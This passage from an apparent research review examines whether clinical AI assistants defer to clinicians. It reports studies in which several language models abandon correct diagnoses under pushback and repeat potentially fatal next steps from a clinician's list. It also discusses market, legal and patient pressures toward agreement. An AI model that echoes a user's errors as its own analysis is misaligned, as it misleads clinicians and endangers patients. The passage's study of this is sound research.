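Filters of this kind appear to be uncommon for drug alerts. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found 10 hospital studies published by May 2023. Only two, one of them the Taiwanese study, predicted users' responses, and neither model was in use. The other model, trained on data from about 3.5 million alerts, could have hidden 54% of them while keeping at least 99% of those that users had accepted. It would hide a much smaller share of accepted alerts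 than the Taiwanese model, but nothing prevents it from hiding a good alert that clinicians habitually ignore.

Predicting what clinicians will dismiss can also help a hospital improve its alerts. According to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), a model trained on two years of Vanderbilt data accurately predicted dismissals from patients' characteristics. If clinicians always dismiss a certain alert for patients in hospice care, for example, staff can consider whether the rule should exclude those patients and decide on clinical grounds instead of simply following past overrides.

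Other developers train their models to find prescribing errors, which can also raise acceptance. Graafsma and colleagues describe a commercial system, MedAware, in an internal medicine department in Israel. It produced alerts for 0.4% of prescriptions, and physicians changed what they were doing after 43% of those alerts. The older system produced alerts for 37.1% of prescriptions, and physicians changed what they were doing after 5.3% of them. The higher acceptance rate probably did reflect better advice, because 85% of the new alerts were clinically relevant, compared with 16% of the old ones. Without the relevance figures, it would have been hard to tell this improvement from the one in Baltimore.

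Acceptance rates also depend on what counts as acceptance. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports an acceptance rate of 56.55% for MedGuard, a system that flags prescriptions inconsistent with the recorded diagnoses. Physicians could accept an alert by changing the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record. Adding the diagnosis makes the record more complete but leaves the treatment unchanged. A system that often offers this option can have a high acceptance rate even if it seldom changes a prescriber's mind.

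### Whether assistants yield to clinicians

Ratings can make a clinical assistant more agreeable only if the underlying model can adapt its answers to the clinician's opinion. Several studies from 2026 show that many models do this, some to an extreme degree.

The most detailed study is by Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models ran in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model first diagnosed the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and recommended next steps, and an instruction to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The researchers ran every version 20 times.

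The instruction did not prevent copying. Models named at least three of the expert clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when working alone and in 93.5% after seeing the list. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers had compiled these lists from the published cases. They also tested GPT-4o with diagnoses that 28 real clinicians had entered in an earlier study, and the share of runs with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

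Copying helps when the clinician is right. When given an expert's list, which always contained the true diagnosis, models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. Lopez and colleagues could not tell how much of this gain came from better reasoning and how much from repeating the list. When they removed the true diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with poor ones, models included it 5.4 points less often on average than they did alone. The drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

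Clinicians had rated how much harm each poor next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning set to high, repeated 11.1%. A clinician could easily miss this kind of agreement because the repeated step appears as part of the model's own analysis, without any statement of agreement. She may then take it as independent support for her plan.

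The researchers also tested what happens when a simulated clinician disputes the model's diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible but wrong alternative if the model had chosen correctly.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
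| Qwen3, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama changed their answers to agree with almost any argument, so their final answers were weak evidence of who was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 seldom abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they also rejected about three quarters of valid corrections.

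Giving reasons did not always make the clinician more persuasive. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one and in 16.5% when she only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.9% of cases with an explanation and 73.9% without one. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an explanation critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, though they did not test this.

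Christophe and colleagues tested the effect of authority more directly, with multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They recorded which questions a model answered correctly, then asked those questions again once for each wrong option, adding "I think the correct answer is" and that option. In another version, the user also claimed to be a medical expert.

The raw sycophancy score is the share of these prompts after which the model adopted the suggested wrong answer. Some models change their answers at random when the wording changes, so the researchers subtract an estimate of how often a model would land on the suggested option by accident:

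adjusted score = raw score − *C* / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options. *C* estimates how much of the model's switching is random, based on how often it switches to a wrong option that the user did not suggest. If the result is negative, the score is zero.

Most of the leading models tested resisted a plain suggestion, with adjusted scores of 0.10 or less. A claim of expertise raised the score from 0.04 to 0.27 for DeepSeek V3.1, from 0.10 to 0.31 for Mistral Large 3 and from 0.03 to 0.17 for GPT-5.2. (The paper's text puts GPT-5.2 at 0.05 or below, but the 0.17 in its table fits better with the model's 11-percentage-point drop in accuracy.) GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons more briefly, reached only 0.05.

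Pressure can also build over a conversation. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, had users push back with increasing force against ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google's Gemini models resisted most, which fits the results of Lopez and colleagues. All ten were easier to talk out of their answers to clear biomedical questions than out of their diagnoses in ambiguous cases, even though a model has better grounds for standing firm on a clear question.

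None of these experiments shows that ratings caused the models to yield. Lopez and colleagues believe that much of the behavior comes from training for ordinary consumers, but they did not compare models trained with and without people's preferences. They also found that the same model can behave very differently depending on how much it reasons before answering.

The prompt also affects how much a model defers. When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure, GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading lists. Christophe and colleagues found that the effect of authority nearly disappeared in some models when the expert's role appeared in the system's background instructions rather than the user's message. A developer may therefore be able to make an assistant less deferential without retraining it. Newer models may respond differently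 from the ones in these studies.

### Whether clinicians reward agreement

Clinicians' ratings can push assistants toward agreement only if clinicians rate an assistant more highly because it agrees with them. The studies of assistants under pressure do not test this. In most of them, the clinician was text written by the researchers, and the real clinicians whose notes Lopez and colleagues reused did not rate the new answers. The case that ratings make clinical assistants sycophantic therefore lacks direct evidence on this point and relies on inference from other findings.

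Some of those findings support the idea that clinicians rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them. Sharma and Cheng's participants preferred agreement, and the mental health professionals and students in Bashkirova and Krpan's experiment trusted recommendations more when they matched their own judgment. But trusting a mock system is not the same as giving a clinical assistant a higher rating. The chest radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed are evidence against the idea. Their tool usually disagreed with them, but they valued it highly because it sometimes found nodules they had missed.

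Ordinary ratings from a working assistant could not show by themselves whether clinicians dislike contradiction, because answers that agree with a competent clinician are more likely to be right. In the invented example, 720 of assistant A's 740 agreeing answers are correct, compared with 180 of the 260 that contradict the clinician. A rater who knew every true diagnosis and cared only about accuracy would therefore approve 97% of the agreeing answers and 69% of the contradicting ones. A developer who saw this gap might wrongly conclude that the rater disliked contradiction.

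In a fair test, clinicians would record their own diagnosis and then rate an answer that researchers had chosen at random to agree or disagree with it. The two kinds of answer should be equally well written and equally accurate. When there are two possible diagnoses, this requires cases that clinicians get wrong about half the time. If the agreeing answers still got higher ratings, the clinicians would be rewarding agreement itself. The most worrying result would be higher ratings for answers that repeated clinicians' mistakes than for answers that corrected them.

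Researchers would also have to decide when to ask for the rating. A thumbs-up button beside the answer records only the first reaction, and a clinician may be annoyed by a contradiction at first but grateful for it a week later, when the biopsy result arrives.

### Whether clinicians' reactions reach training

Even if clinicians reward agreement, their ratings may have little influence on the models they use. Developers often pay raters to compare answers from someone else's conversation. These raters have no diagnosis of their own to defend, so they should find it easier to prefer a correction. They may still favor the answer that agrees with the clinician if they can't tell which is right, or if they think a polite assistant should defer to a doctor.

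Developers can also reward accuracy directly, using exam questions with known answers or a rubric that lists what a good reply to a medical question must contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores answers against criteria written by physicians. Under such a rubric, assistant B in the invented example would score lower than A, because it would get no points for repeating the clinician's mistakes.

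A rubric protects against sycophancy only if the test includes users who are wrong. Many medical benchmarks present a case and ask for a diagnosis without mentioning anyone's opinion, so a model can score very well and still defer to a confident clinician who is wrong. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on exam questions fell by almost 20 percentage points when a self-described expert suggested wrong answers. Developers could add such prompts to their training and reward the model for keeping its correct answer. They would also need cases where the clinician is right and the model is wrong, or they might produce the stubbornness that Lopez and colleagues found in some reasoning models.

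Privacy rules may also keep clinicians' conversations out of training. OpenAI, for example, does not by default train on conversations from its business products, which include a workspace for healthcare organizations. But if a physician uses a personal ChatGPT account, the company may train on those conversations unless the physician opts out.

Keeping clinical conversations out of training does not remove habits that a model has learned elsewhere. If consumers' ratings have made a model deferential, it will be just as deferential in a hospital that buys access to it. Lopez and colleagues argue that health systems will probably need a way to influence the later stages of training so that they can select for independent reasoning. That would help only if they chose the right target. A hospital that tuned an assistant to raise its own clinicians' approval rate could recreate the problem, because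 the ratings would come from the people whose mistakes the assistant is supposed to catch.

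## Whether buyers and users favor agreeable products

Clinicians' reactions can influence which assistants succeed even if no company trains a model on them, because a clinician who dislikes being contradicted can switch to another assistant. The market argument is that agreeable products gain ground, whether or not anyone set out to build them, because clinicians keep using tools that agree with them, sellers depend on usage and satisfaction, and buyers can't easily tell how accurate a product is. Cheng and colleagues raise the same worry about consumer chatbots in the preprint of their study of personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025).

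The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro make a similar argument about news in *Media Bias and Reputation*. In their model, readers don't know how good a newspaper is, so they think better of one whose reports match what they already expected. Newspapers therefore slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs to look accurate. This can leave everyone worse off, even though the readers' inference is reasonable. A clinician makes the same inference when she trusts a new system more because it agreed with her.

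The model also predicts when the slant will be small. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that a news company has more reason to tell the truth when the truth is likely to come out later. Competition between independently owned newspapers can also reduce the slant. How far the model applies to clinical assistants therefore depends on how often clinicians learn who was right and whether they compare products.

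### How clinical assistants reach clinicians

In late 2026, American clinicians may choose an AI assistant themselves, often at no cost, or use one that their hospital has installed. OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with citations to the literature, began with individual physicians. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the company gave them free access and made its money from advertisements. Investors now value OpenEvidence at $12 billion. Its rival Doximity also started with advertising-supported products for doctors.

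Both companies have since turned to hospitals. OpenEvidence announced its first agreement with a whole health system, Mount Sinai in New York, in March 2026, and Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles followed in May (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*). In December, OpenEvidence offered to connect its assistant to the electronic records of any US hospital for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Doximity says that 150 health systems use its AI tools.

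Abridge also works through institutions. Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* that the company is extending its assistant, which draws on the patient's chart, to all clinicians at its partner health systems.

Clinicians' preferences probably matter most when clinicians choose the product. A physician who finds a free assistant irritating can switch to another, but a prescriber usually can't replace the hospital's drug alerts. This may help explain why hospitals still use alert software even though clinicians override most of its warnings.

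Clinicians can still influence what a hospital installs. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature, expands hospital footprint with Cedars-Sinai tie-up*, a Mount Sinai executive said the health system's doctors "were asking for it." A company that first wins over individual physicians can then approach their hospital with a product many of the staff already use.

### What sellers count as success

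OpenEvidence promotes itself mainly with usage figures. In a press release with Sutter Health, a Californian health system, the company said that more than 40% of American physicians use its product on an average day. In another announcement, Sutter Health reported more than 20 million OpenEvidence consultations in January 2026. Hospitals sometimes measure success by usage too. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) reported strong growth in users and questions after installing OpenEvidence in March.

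These figures matter commercially because a company that sells advertisements generally earns more when physicians come back more often. The figures don't show whether the answers were right. It is also less clear how OpenEvidence will earn money from hospitals that pay nothing. Seugling (2026) notes in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* that the December announcement did not explain this and included no data on accuracy or patient outcomes.

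Doximity has advertised physicians' preferences among clinical AI tools. For its *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians put the same clinical question to the company's assistant DoxGPT and to another tool of their choice, then said which answered it better. In 1,315 comparisons, they chose DoxGPT 61% of the time and OpenEvidence 26%.

Doximity says that physicians favored DoxGPT more than twice as often as its nearest competitor, OpenEvidence, but this overstates DoxGPT's lead. DoxGPT took part in every comparison, whereas OpenEvidence could win only when a physician had picked it as the alternative. If physicians picked OpenEvidence in two thirds of the comparisons, for example, it won 39% of those. Doximity also paid the participants, who were its members, although it says it did not reward any particular answer.

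The physicians' reasons had little obvious connection to whether a product agreed with them. They mentioned access to journals, a drug reference, easier formatting, faster answers and no full-screen advertisements. But they did not record their own opinions before reading the answers, so agreement could have affected their choices without anyone noticing.

Surveys are another way user satisfaction can affect what hospitals buy. KLAS Research, an American company, interviews health care organizations about the software they use and publishes ratings that sellers often advertise. Hospitals can learn about slow software or poor technical support from such surveys, but the surveys are less useful for detecting wrong advice because users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

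Sellers advertise accuracy too. In *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, Bruce (2026) reports that an OpenEvidence model answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Two companies also advertised different results from the same study of clinical AI. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Doximity's chief medical officer, Phull (2026), promoted the company's safety results, while OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in the study had chosen its product more often than all other chatbots combined.

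Sellers care about usage and satisfaction, but they also think a reputation for accuracy will help them sell. Neither fact shows that clinicians keep using a product because it agrees with them.

### Whether users want more agreement

The strongest evidence against the market argument comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). The researchers asked 1,500 members of the public to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. Some talked to an ordinary version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and others to a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

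The ordinary chatbots were 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Yet participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower for usefulness (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and enjoyment (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance.

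Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that companies have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic. But they did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary version, so their study cannot show whether users would accept more contradiction than they get now.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did test such a version. They had 200 Americans discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, two were instructed to be more agreeable, and an "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful.

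On average, participants rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. They did not rate either of the more agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

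The participants never saw the factual test, and their own topics had no correct answers, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. The instructions may also have changed the model's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it.

The two studies are fairly consistent. People seem to dislike assistants that are less agreeable than today's, but they don't reward companies for making them more agreeable. If clinicians react the same way, it would be costly for a company to offer a more independent assistant, but the market would not make assistants steadily more sycophantic.

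Clinicians may well react differently. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians decided whether simulated trauma patients needed urgent interventions such as a blood transfusion. They worked without AI, with an AI summary of the patient's information, or with a summary and a recommendation. The recommendation came last, when many participants had already made an initial decision, and it was sometimes wrong. The version with recommendations was still the most popular. Some participants liked having a check on their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

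The radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed also valued a tool that often contradicted them but sometimes found what they had missed. The German radiologists who had almost abandoned their stroke system did not want it to agree with them either. These studies are small, but they suggest clinicians will keep a tool that disagrees with them if they find its disagreements useful.

Clinicians may unintentionally favor agreement when they try out a new assistant. Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, told Palmer that doctors' training enables them to judge such systems. The company says doctors typically begin with questions they can already answer and ask harder ones once they trust the product. This is a sensible way to catch obvious mistakes, but unless a doctor checks the evidence when she and the assistant disagree, it favors an assistant that makes the same errors as the doctor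 over one that corrects them.

No study has yet established that clinicians are more likely to keep using an assistant because it agrees with them. The market argument depends on this idea, which is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from people outside medicine.

### Whether buyers can judge accuracy

A hospital that wanted to buy the most accurate assistant would have trouble identifying it. A study published in June 2026 by researchers at NYU Langone Health compared two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers used 500 multiple-choice questions, 500 questions based on medical conversations and 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked at work. The clinical assistants did worse than the general models on all three sets.

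OpenEvidence objected that the general models might have learned the published test answers during training and that NYU was developing a competing product. Soon afterward, another group released a comparison in which physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models, using more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence users. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, notes that the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians. The lead researcher, Jean Feng, suggested that the choice of questions and the scoring method might explain the conflicting results.

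Both comparisons relied partly on physicians' opinions of the answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that such ratings favor general models because those models are more fluent and conversational. A buyer who relies on these ratings may therefore be measuring satisfaction again.

The study that both Doximity and OpenEvidence advertised is more useful to buyers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, rated how much harm could follow from taking or omitting each of more than 4,000 possible actions. Four clinical assistants made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models.

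These results suggest that the clinical assistants were safer as a group, but the differences between them were too small to show which was safest. Physicians' choice of assistant also seems to have depended little on accuracy. In part of the same study, physicians could consult any tool they liked. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence was the most popular language model and that nobody chose Doximity's, although the safety test found no clear difference between the two. Physicians' familiarity with a tool probably explains these choices better than whether the tool agreed with them.

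The safety test scores one answer per case, so it can't measure whether an assistant would give way when a physician objected. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A company can therefore improve its score by making answers more complete. An assistant that endorsed a clinician's plan and then added several useful items might both score well and please the clinician.

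Buyers learn even less from exam questions about how an assistant behaves at work. In its introduction to a report on the state of clinical AI, Stanford Medicine (2026) warns that many claims of superhuman performance rely on narrow tests that leave out the uncertainty of ordinary care. Ghassemi thinks there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improve patients' outcomes.

Clinicians may not be able to fill this gap from experience. They often don't learn the true diagnosis, and even when physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw every outcome, they failed to notice that an AI's classification was useless. Comparing several assistants should help reveal mistakes, but Doximity itself attributes the similarity of many answers to comparable underlying models, which may share the same errors.

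Independent tests are becoming easier to run. Clinical AI companies often don't let researchers submit questions automatically, and the NYU team had to type every question by hand. After Wu and colleagues published sample cases and their scoring method, more companies agreed to automated testing, though UpToDate's assistant does not appear in the results. Buyers still can't easily see how accurate these products are, but this could change within a few years.

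### The legal cost of rejecting advice

A clinician may also prefer agreement because disagreement creates evidence against her. If a radiologist dismisses a spot that an AI marked on a scan and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can point to the mark. Doximity's chief executive, Jeff Tangney, told Palmer that doctors worry about whether a tool puts their license at risk. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with a sham AI followed its wrong advice somewhat more often when they thought its results would stay on file.

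Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this worry is reasonable. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A real jury would hear from experts and deliberate, so the effect in court could be larger or smaller.

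Lawsuits also give a misleading picture of how often clinicians are right to reject advice. If a radiologist dismisses 100 of an AI's marks, of which 95 are false alarms and five are cancers, only the five can lead to a claim for a missed cancer, and the AI was right about all of them. Nobody is likely to sue over the 95 correct dismissals, although they may have spared patients unnecessary tests.

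Legal fears do not necessarily favor agreeable products. A clinician can protect herself most directly by following the advice, which changes her behavior but not the product. Legal fears would affect the market only if clinicians or hospitals chose tools that contradicted them less often, or kept the tools' advice out of the record. They might also make a hospital want an assistant that catches more mistakes. Mastrianni and colleagues call for clear policies on who is responsible when clinicians use AI, which could change these incentives.

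### How patients react to disagreement

Patients may think less of a clinician who contradicts an AI, depending on the direction of the disagreement. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung cancer scan that showed a small nodule. One group saw only the radiologist's opinion, and the others also saw an AI's.

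In three of the four groups, the radiologist recommended another scan in six months. In the fourth, the AI recommended waiting and the radiologist wanted more imaging right away.

| | Radiologist alone | AI agreed | AI wanted less testing | AI wanted more testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.01 |
| Chose the test the radiologist recommended | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
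| Would recommend the radiologist (1 to 10) | 7.24 | 7.40 | 7.43 | 6.47 |

Participants rated the radiologist lower only when the AI recommended more testing. The AI's agreement did not significantly raise the radiologist's ratings, so these results do not suggest that patients reward agreement in general. Patients seem to want any sign of danger followed up, whether it comes from the radiologist or the AI.

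Participants who generally prefer more medical care agreed more strongly than others with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did, while those who prefer less care agreed less strongly. But people who prefer less care did not significantly favor the radiologist who recommended waiting against the AI's advice. Madanay suggests that they may have thought the AI was more accurate, or that the word "cancer" may have made them more willing to have tests.

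Real patients might react differently. Probably few of these participants were candidates for lung cancer screening, they had no relationship with the radiologist, and nobody told them how accurate the radiologist or the AI was. Still, Madanay adapted the questions about recommending and rating the radiologist from a standard American survey of patients' experiences, so a similar reaction could appear in the scores hospitals collect.

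A smaller experiment did find a benefit from agreement. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State-led study in which 135 American adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex," an AI chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

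When the assistant, Dr. Alex, agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among those who believe machines are more accurate and objective than people.

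The doctor in this experiment was a chatbot, and the conversation was about stress rather than a possible cancer, so the results are hard to apply to an ordinary hospital visit. In both experiments, the patient could also see the AI's opinion. When a physician consults an assistant privately, the patient may never know that the two disagreed. Patients' reactions are therefore more likely to affect products whose results appear in a report that patients can read.

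A hospital worried about such reactions could buy an image reader that marks fewer suspicious spots, or its radiologists could order more tests. Madanay warns that clinicians may feel compelled to agree with an AI or to recommend more testing than it does, which could lead to unnecessary procedures.

### Pressures toward warning and accuracy

The market for drug alerts seems to have favored too many warnings. Companies that sell alert software have a reason to warn too often, because they may be blamed if they leave out a warning and a patient comes to harm. A useless warning mostly burdens clinicians, who spend a few seconds dismissing it and may pay less attention to the next one.

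The fivefold rise in alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital after it switched to commercial software fits this explanation but does not prove that fear of blame caused the increase. A company that serves many hospitals also can't easily tailor its rules to each one and may leave that work to its customers.

A company that makes a clinical assistant could face similar pressure, which might lead the company to add warnings and long lists of possible diagnoses. These additions would not necessarily make the assistant more likely to contradict a clinician, because it could still approve her plan while mentioning enough risks to protect the company.

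Hospitals have a financial reason to want an assistant that disagrees with doctors. They bear part of the cost of mistakes, through longer stays and lawsuits, so an assistant that catches errors could save them money. But complaints from irritated doctors are much easier to notice than these savings, because an expense that was avoided doesn't appear in the hospital's accounts.

Regulators could also favor accuracy, but in the United States their influence differs between products. Madanay reports that the FDA had authorized 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024, about three quarters of them in radiology. Clinical chatbots like those from OpenEvidence and Doximity do not go through the same review, according to Palmer.

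Published tests may partly make up for this. Nadler told Palmer that he did not see benchmarks having much influence on doctors, but his company responded quickly to the NYU results and later advertised its perfect exam score. A Kaiser Permanente executive wrote that he had never seen a paper provoke such reactions in the health AI community. Companies evidently believe that people who matter to them, perhaps hospital managers or investors, read the results.

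### Whether agreeable products have gained ground

If users consistently rewarded more agreement, chatbots should have become more sycophantic over time. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the same 60 messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But among models released since 2024, the trend toward more sycophancy was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

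This counts against the strong version of the market argument, that competition makes each generation of assistants more agreeable than the last. Companies may still have settled on a level of agreement that users like and have little reason to reduce it. The messages were also about everyday and economic decisions, and the models were general-purpose. There is no comparable record of how clinical assistants have changed.

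In medicine, sellers' interest in usage is well documented, and buyers' difficulty in judging accuracy is nearly as clear. It is plausible but untested that clinicians keep using assistants because the assistants agree with them, and that agreeable clinical products win customers from more independent ones. OpenEvidence's growth does not settle either question, since its being free, convenient and familiar could also explain that growth.

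A company with enough users could test directly whether clinicians favor a more agreeable assistant. It could randomly give them one of two equally accurate versions, one of which adapts more readily to their stated opinions, and compare how many in each group still use it six months later. The company would have to limit the risk to patients, for instance by having both versions warn about dangerous plans. If more clinicians stayed with the adaptable version, that would provide the evidence the market argument currently lacks.

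## Ways of presenting disagreement so that it is considered

To help clinicians benefit from disagreement, developers can change how a system presents its advice as well as what it advises. A good presentation leads clinicians to change their minds more often when the system is right, but no more often when it is wrong.

### Two switching rates

To measure this, researchers need to know what each clinician thought before she saw the advice. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, they can then calculate two rates from the cases where she and the system disagree. The helpful switching rate is the share of her wrong diagnoses that she corrects when the system is right, and the harmful switching rate is the share of her correct diagnoses that she gives up when the system is wrong. In the German melanoma study with 109 physicians, the helpful rate was 55% and the harmful rate was 44%.

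An acceptance rate mixes the two. If the system is right in a share *q* of disagreements, *h* is the helpful switching rate and *m* the harmful one, then

acceptance rate in disagreements = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*m*

net gain in correct diagnoses per disagreement = *qh* − (1 − *q*)*m*

Every harmful switch therefore raises the acceptance rate but lowers the net gain. Suppose that a clinician and a system disagree 100 times, that the system is right in 60 of those cases, and that its developer tries two new displays:

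| | Original display | More persuasive display | Display that makes advice easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful switches, out of 60 | 30 (50%) | 42 (70%) | 36 (60%) |
| Harmful switches, out of 40 | 16 (40%) | 28 (70%) | 10 (25%) |
| Acceptance rate | 46% | 70% | 46% |
| Net gain in correct diagnoses | 14 | 14 | 26 |

The persuasive display raises the acceptance rate by 24 percentage points but does not increase the number of correct diagnoses. The other display nearly doubles the gain in correct diagnoses without changing the acceptance rate, so a hospital that tracked only acceptance would miss the improvement.

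The net gain can also mislead. If the system were right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, the persuasive display would gain 56 correct diagnoses and the easier-to-check display about 52. Patients would be slightly better off with the persuasive display, but only while the system stayed that accurate, because clinicians using that display would accept bad advice as readily as good. Researchers therefore need to report both switching rates. They also need to consider how serious the errors are, since a missed melanoma is worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

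### Critiquing the clinician's plan

In the early 1980s, some developers tried to make disagreement more acceptable by having the computer comment on the physician's plan instead of issuing a rival one. ONCOCIN, a program from Stanford, recommended chemotherapy for cancer patients. Physicians found it annoying to have to override its recommendations. In 1983, Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted the program so that the physician entered her plan first. ONCOCIN then compared that plan with its own and explained the important differences.

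ATTENDING, a program for anesthetists, was designed from the start to critique their plans. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, argued that programs that imitate a physician's decision-making end up telling her how to practice medicine. He thought that critiquing her plan instead would have social, medical and legal advantages. ATTENDING mainly identified and discussed a plan's risks and the trade-offs between them. For example, if an anesthetist planned to put a breathing tube into a patient who has asthma and has recently eaten, a useful critique would mention that the tube protects the lungs from stomach contents but can set off an asthma attack.

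Critiquing has some practical advantages. If the physician's plan is sound, the program has little to add, and if one drug is a poor choice, she can replace it and keep the rest. But because a critique starts from her plan, it may improve a mediocre plan when a completely different one would be better. She also has to enter the plan, which takes time unless she would have typed it into the ordering software anyway.

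TraumAID is a program that advises on the first treatment of severe injuries. Its developers turned to *critiquing* after physicians in an early pilot study disliked the constant display of the program's entire plan. In critiquing, the program receives the actions the physician intends to take and responds to them. The developers hypothesized that this would do more to influence physicians and help patients than displaying the whole plan.

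These arguments were mostly about what physicians would tolerate. Miller's other paper on his program, *ATTENDING*, suggests only that the approach may prove more acceptable. He was using the program experimentally to teach anesthesia residents. A physician who finds a critique more acceptable than a rival plan may be no better at telling good criticism from bad.

Early critiquing systems had one advantage over today's clinical assistants. ONCOCIN worked out its recommendation from fixed rules, so the physician's plan could not change it. A language model that is given the physician's plan before it generates a recommendation may simply copy the plan.

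### Combining two opinions

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tests a modern method related to critiquing. It reports the trial of 70 US physicians that Bihorac describes, in which the order of the two opinions had no clear effect on reasoning scores. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a physician but did not retrain it. The physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

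One group of 43 physicians first diagnosed each case with ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis and a synthesis of the two opinions. The synthesis was a table listing each diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it, and the evidence for and against it. The physicians could question the AI before keeping or revising their answers. The other 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering, and could open the synthesis afterward.

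Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when the AI's opinion came second, and 85% when it came first. The trial was designed to detect a gap of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller difference between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's average.

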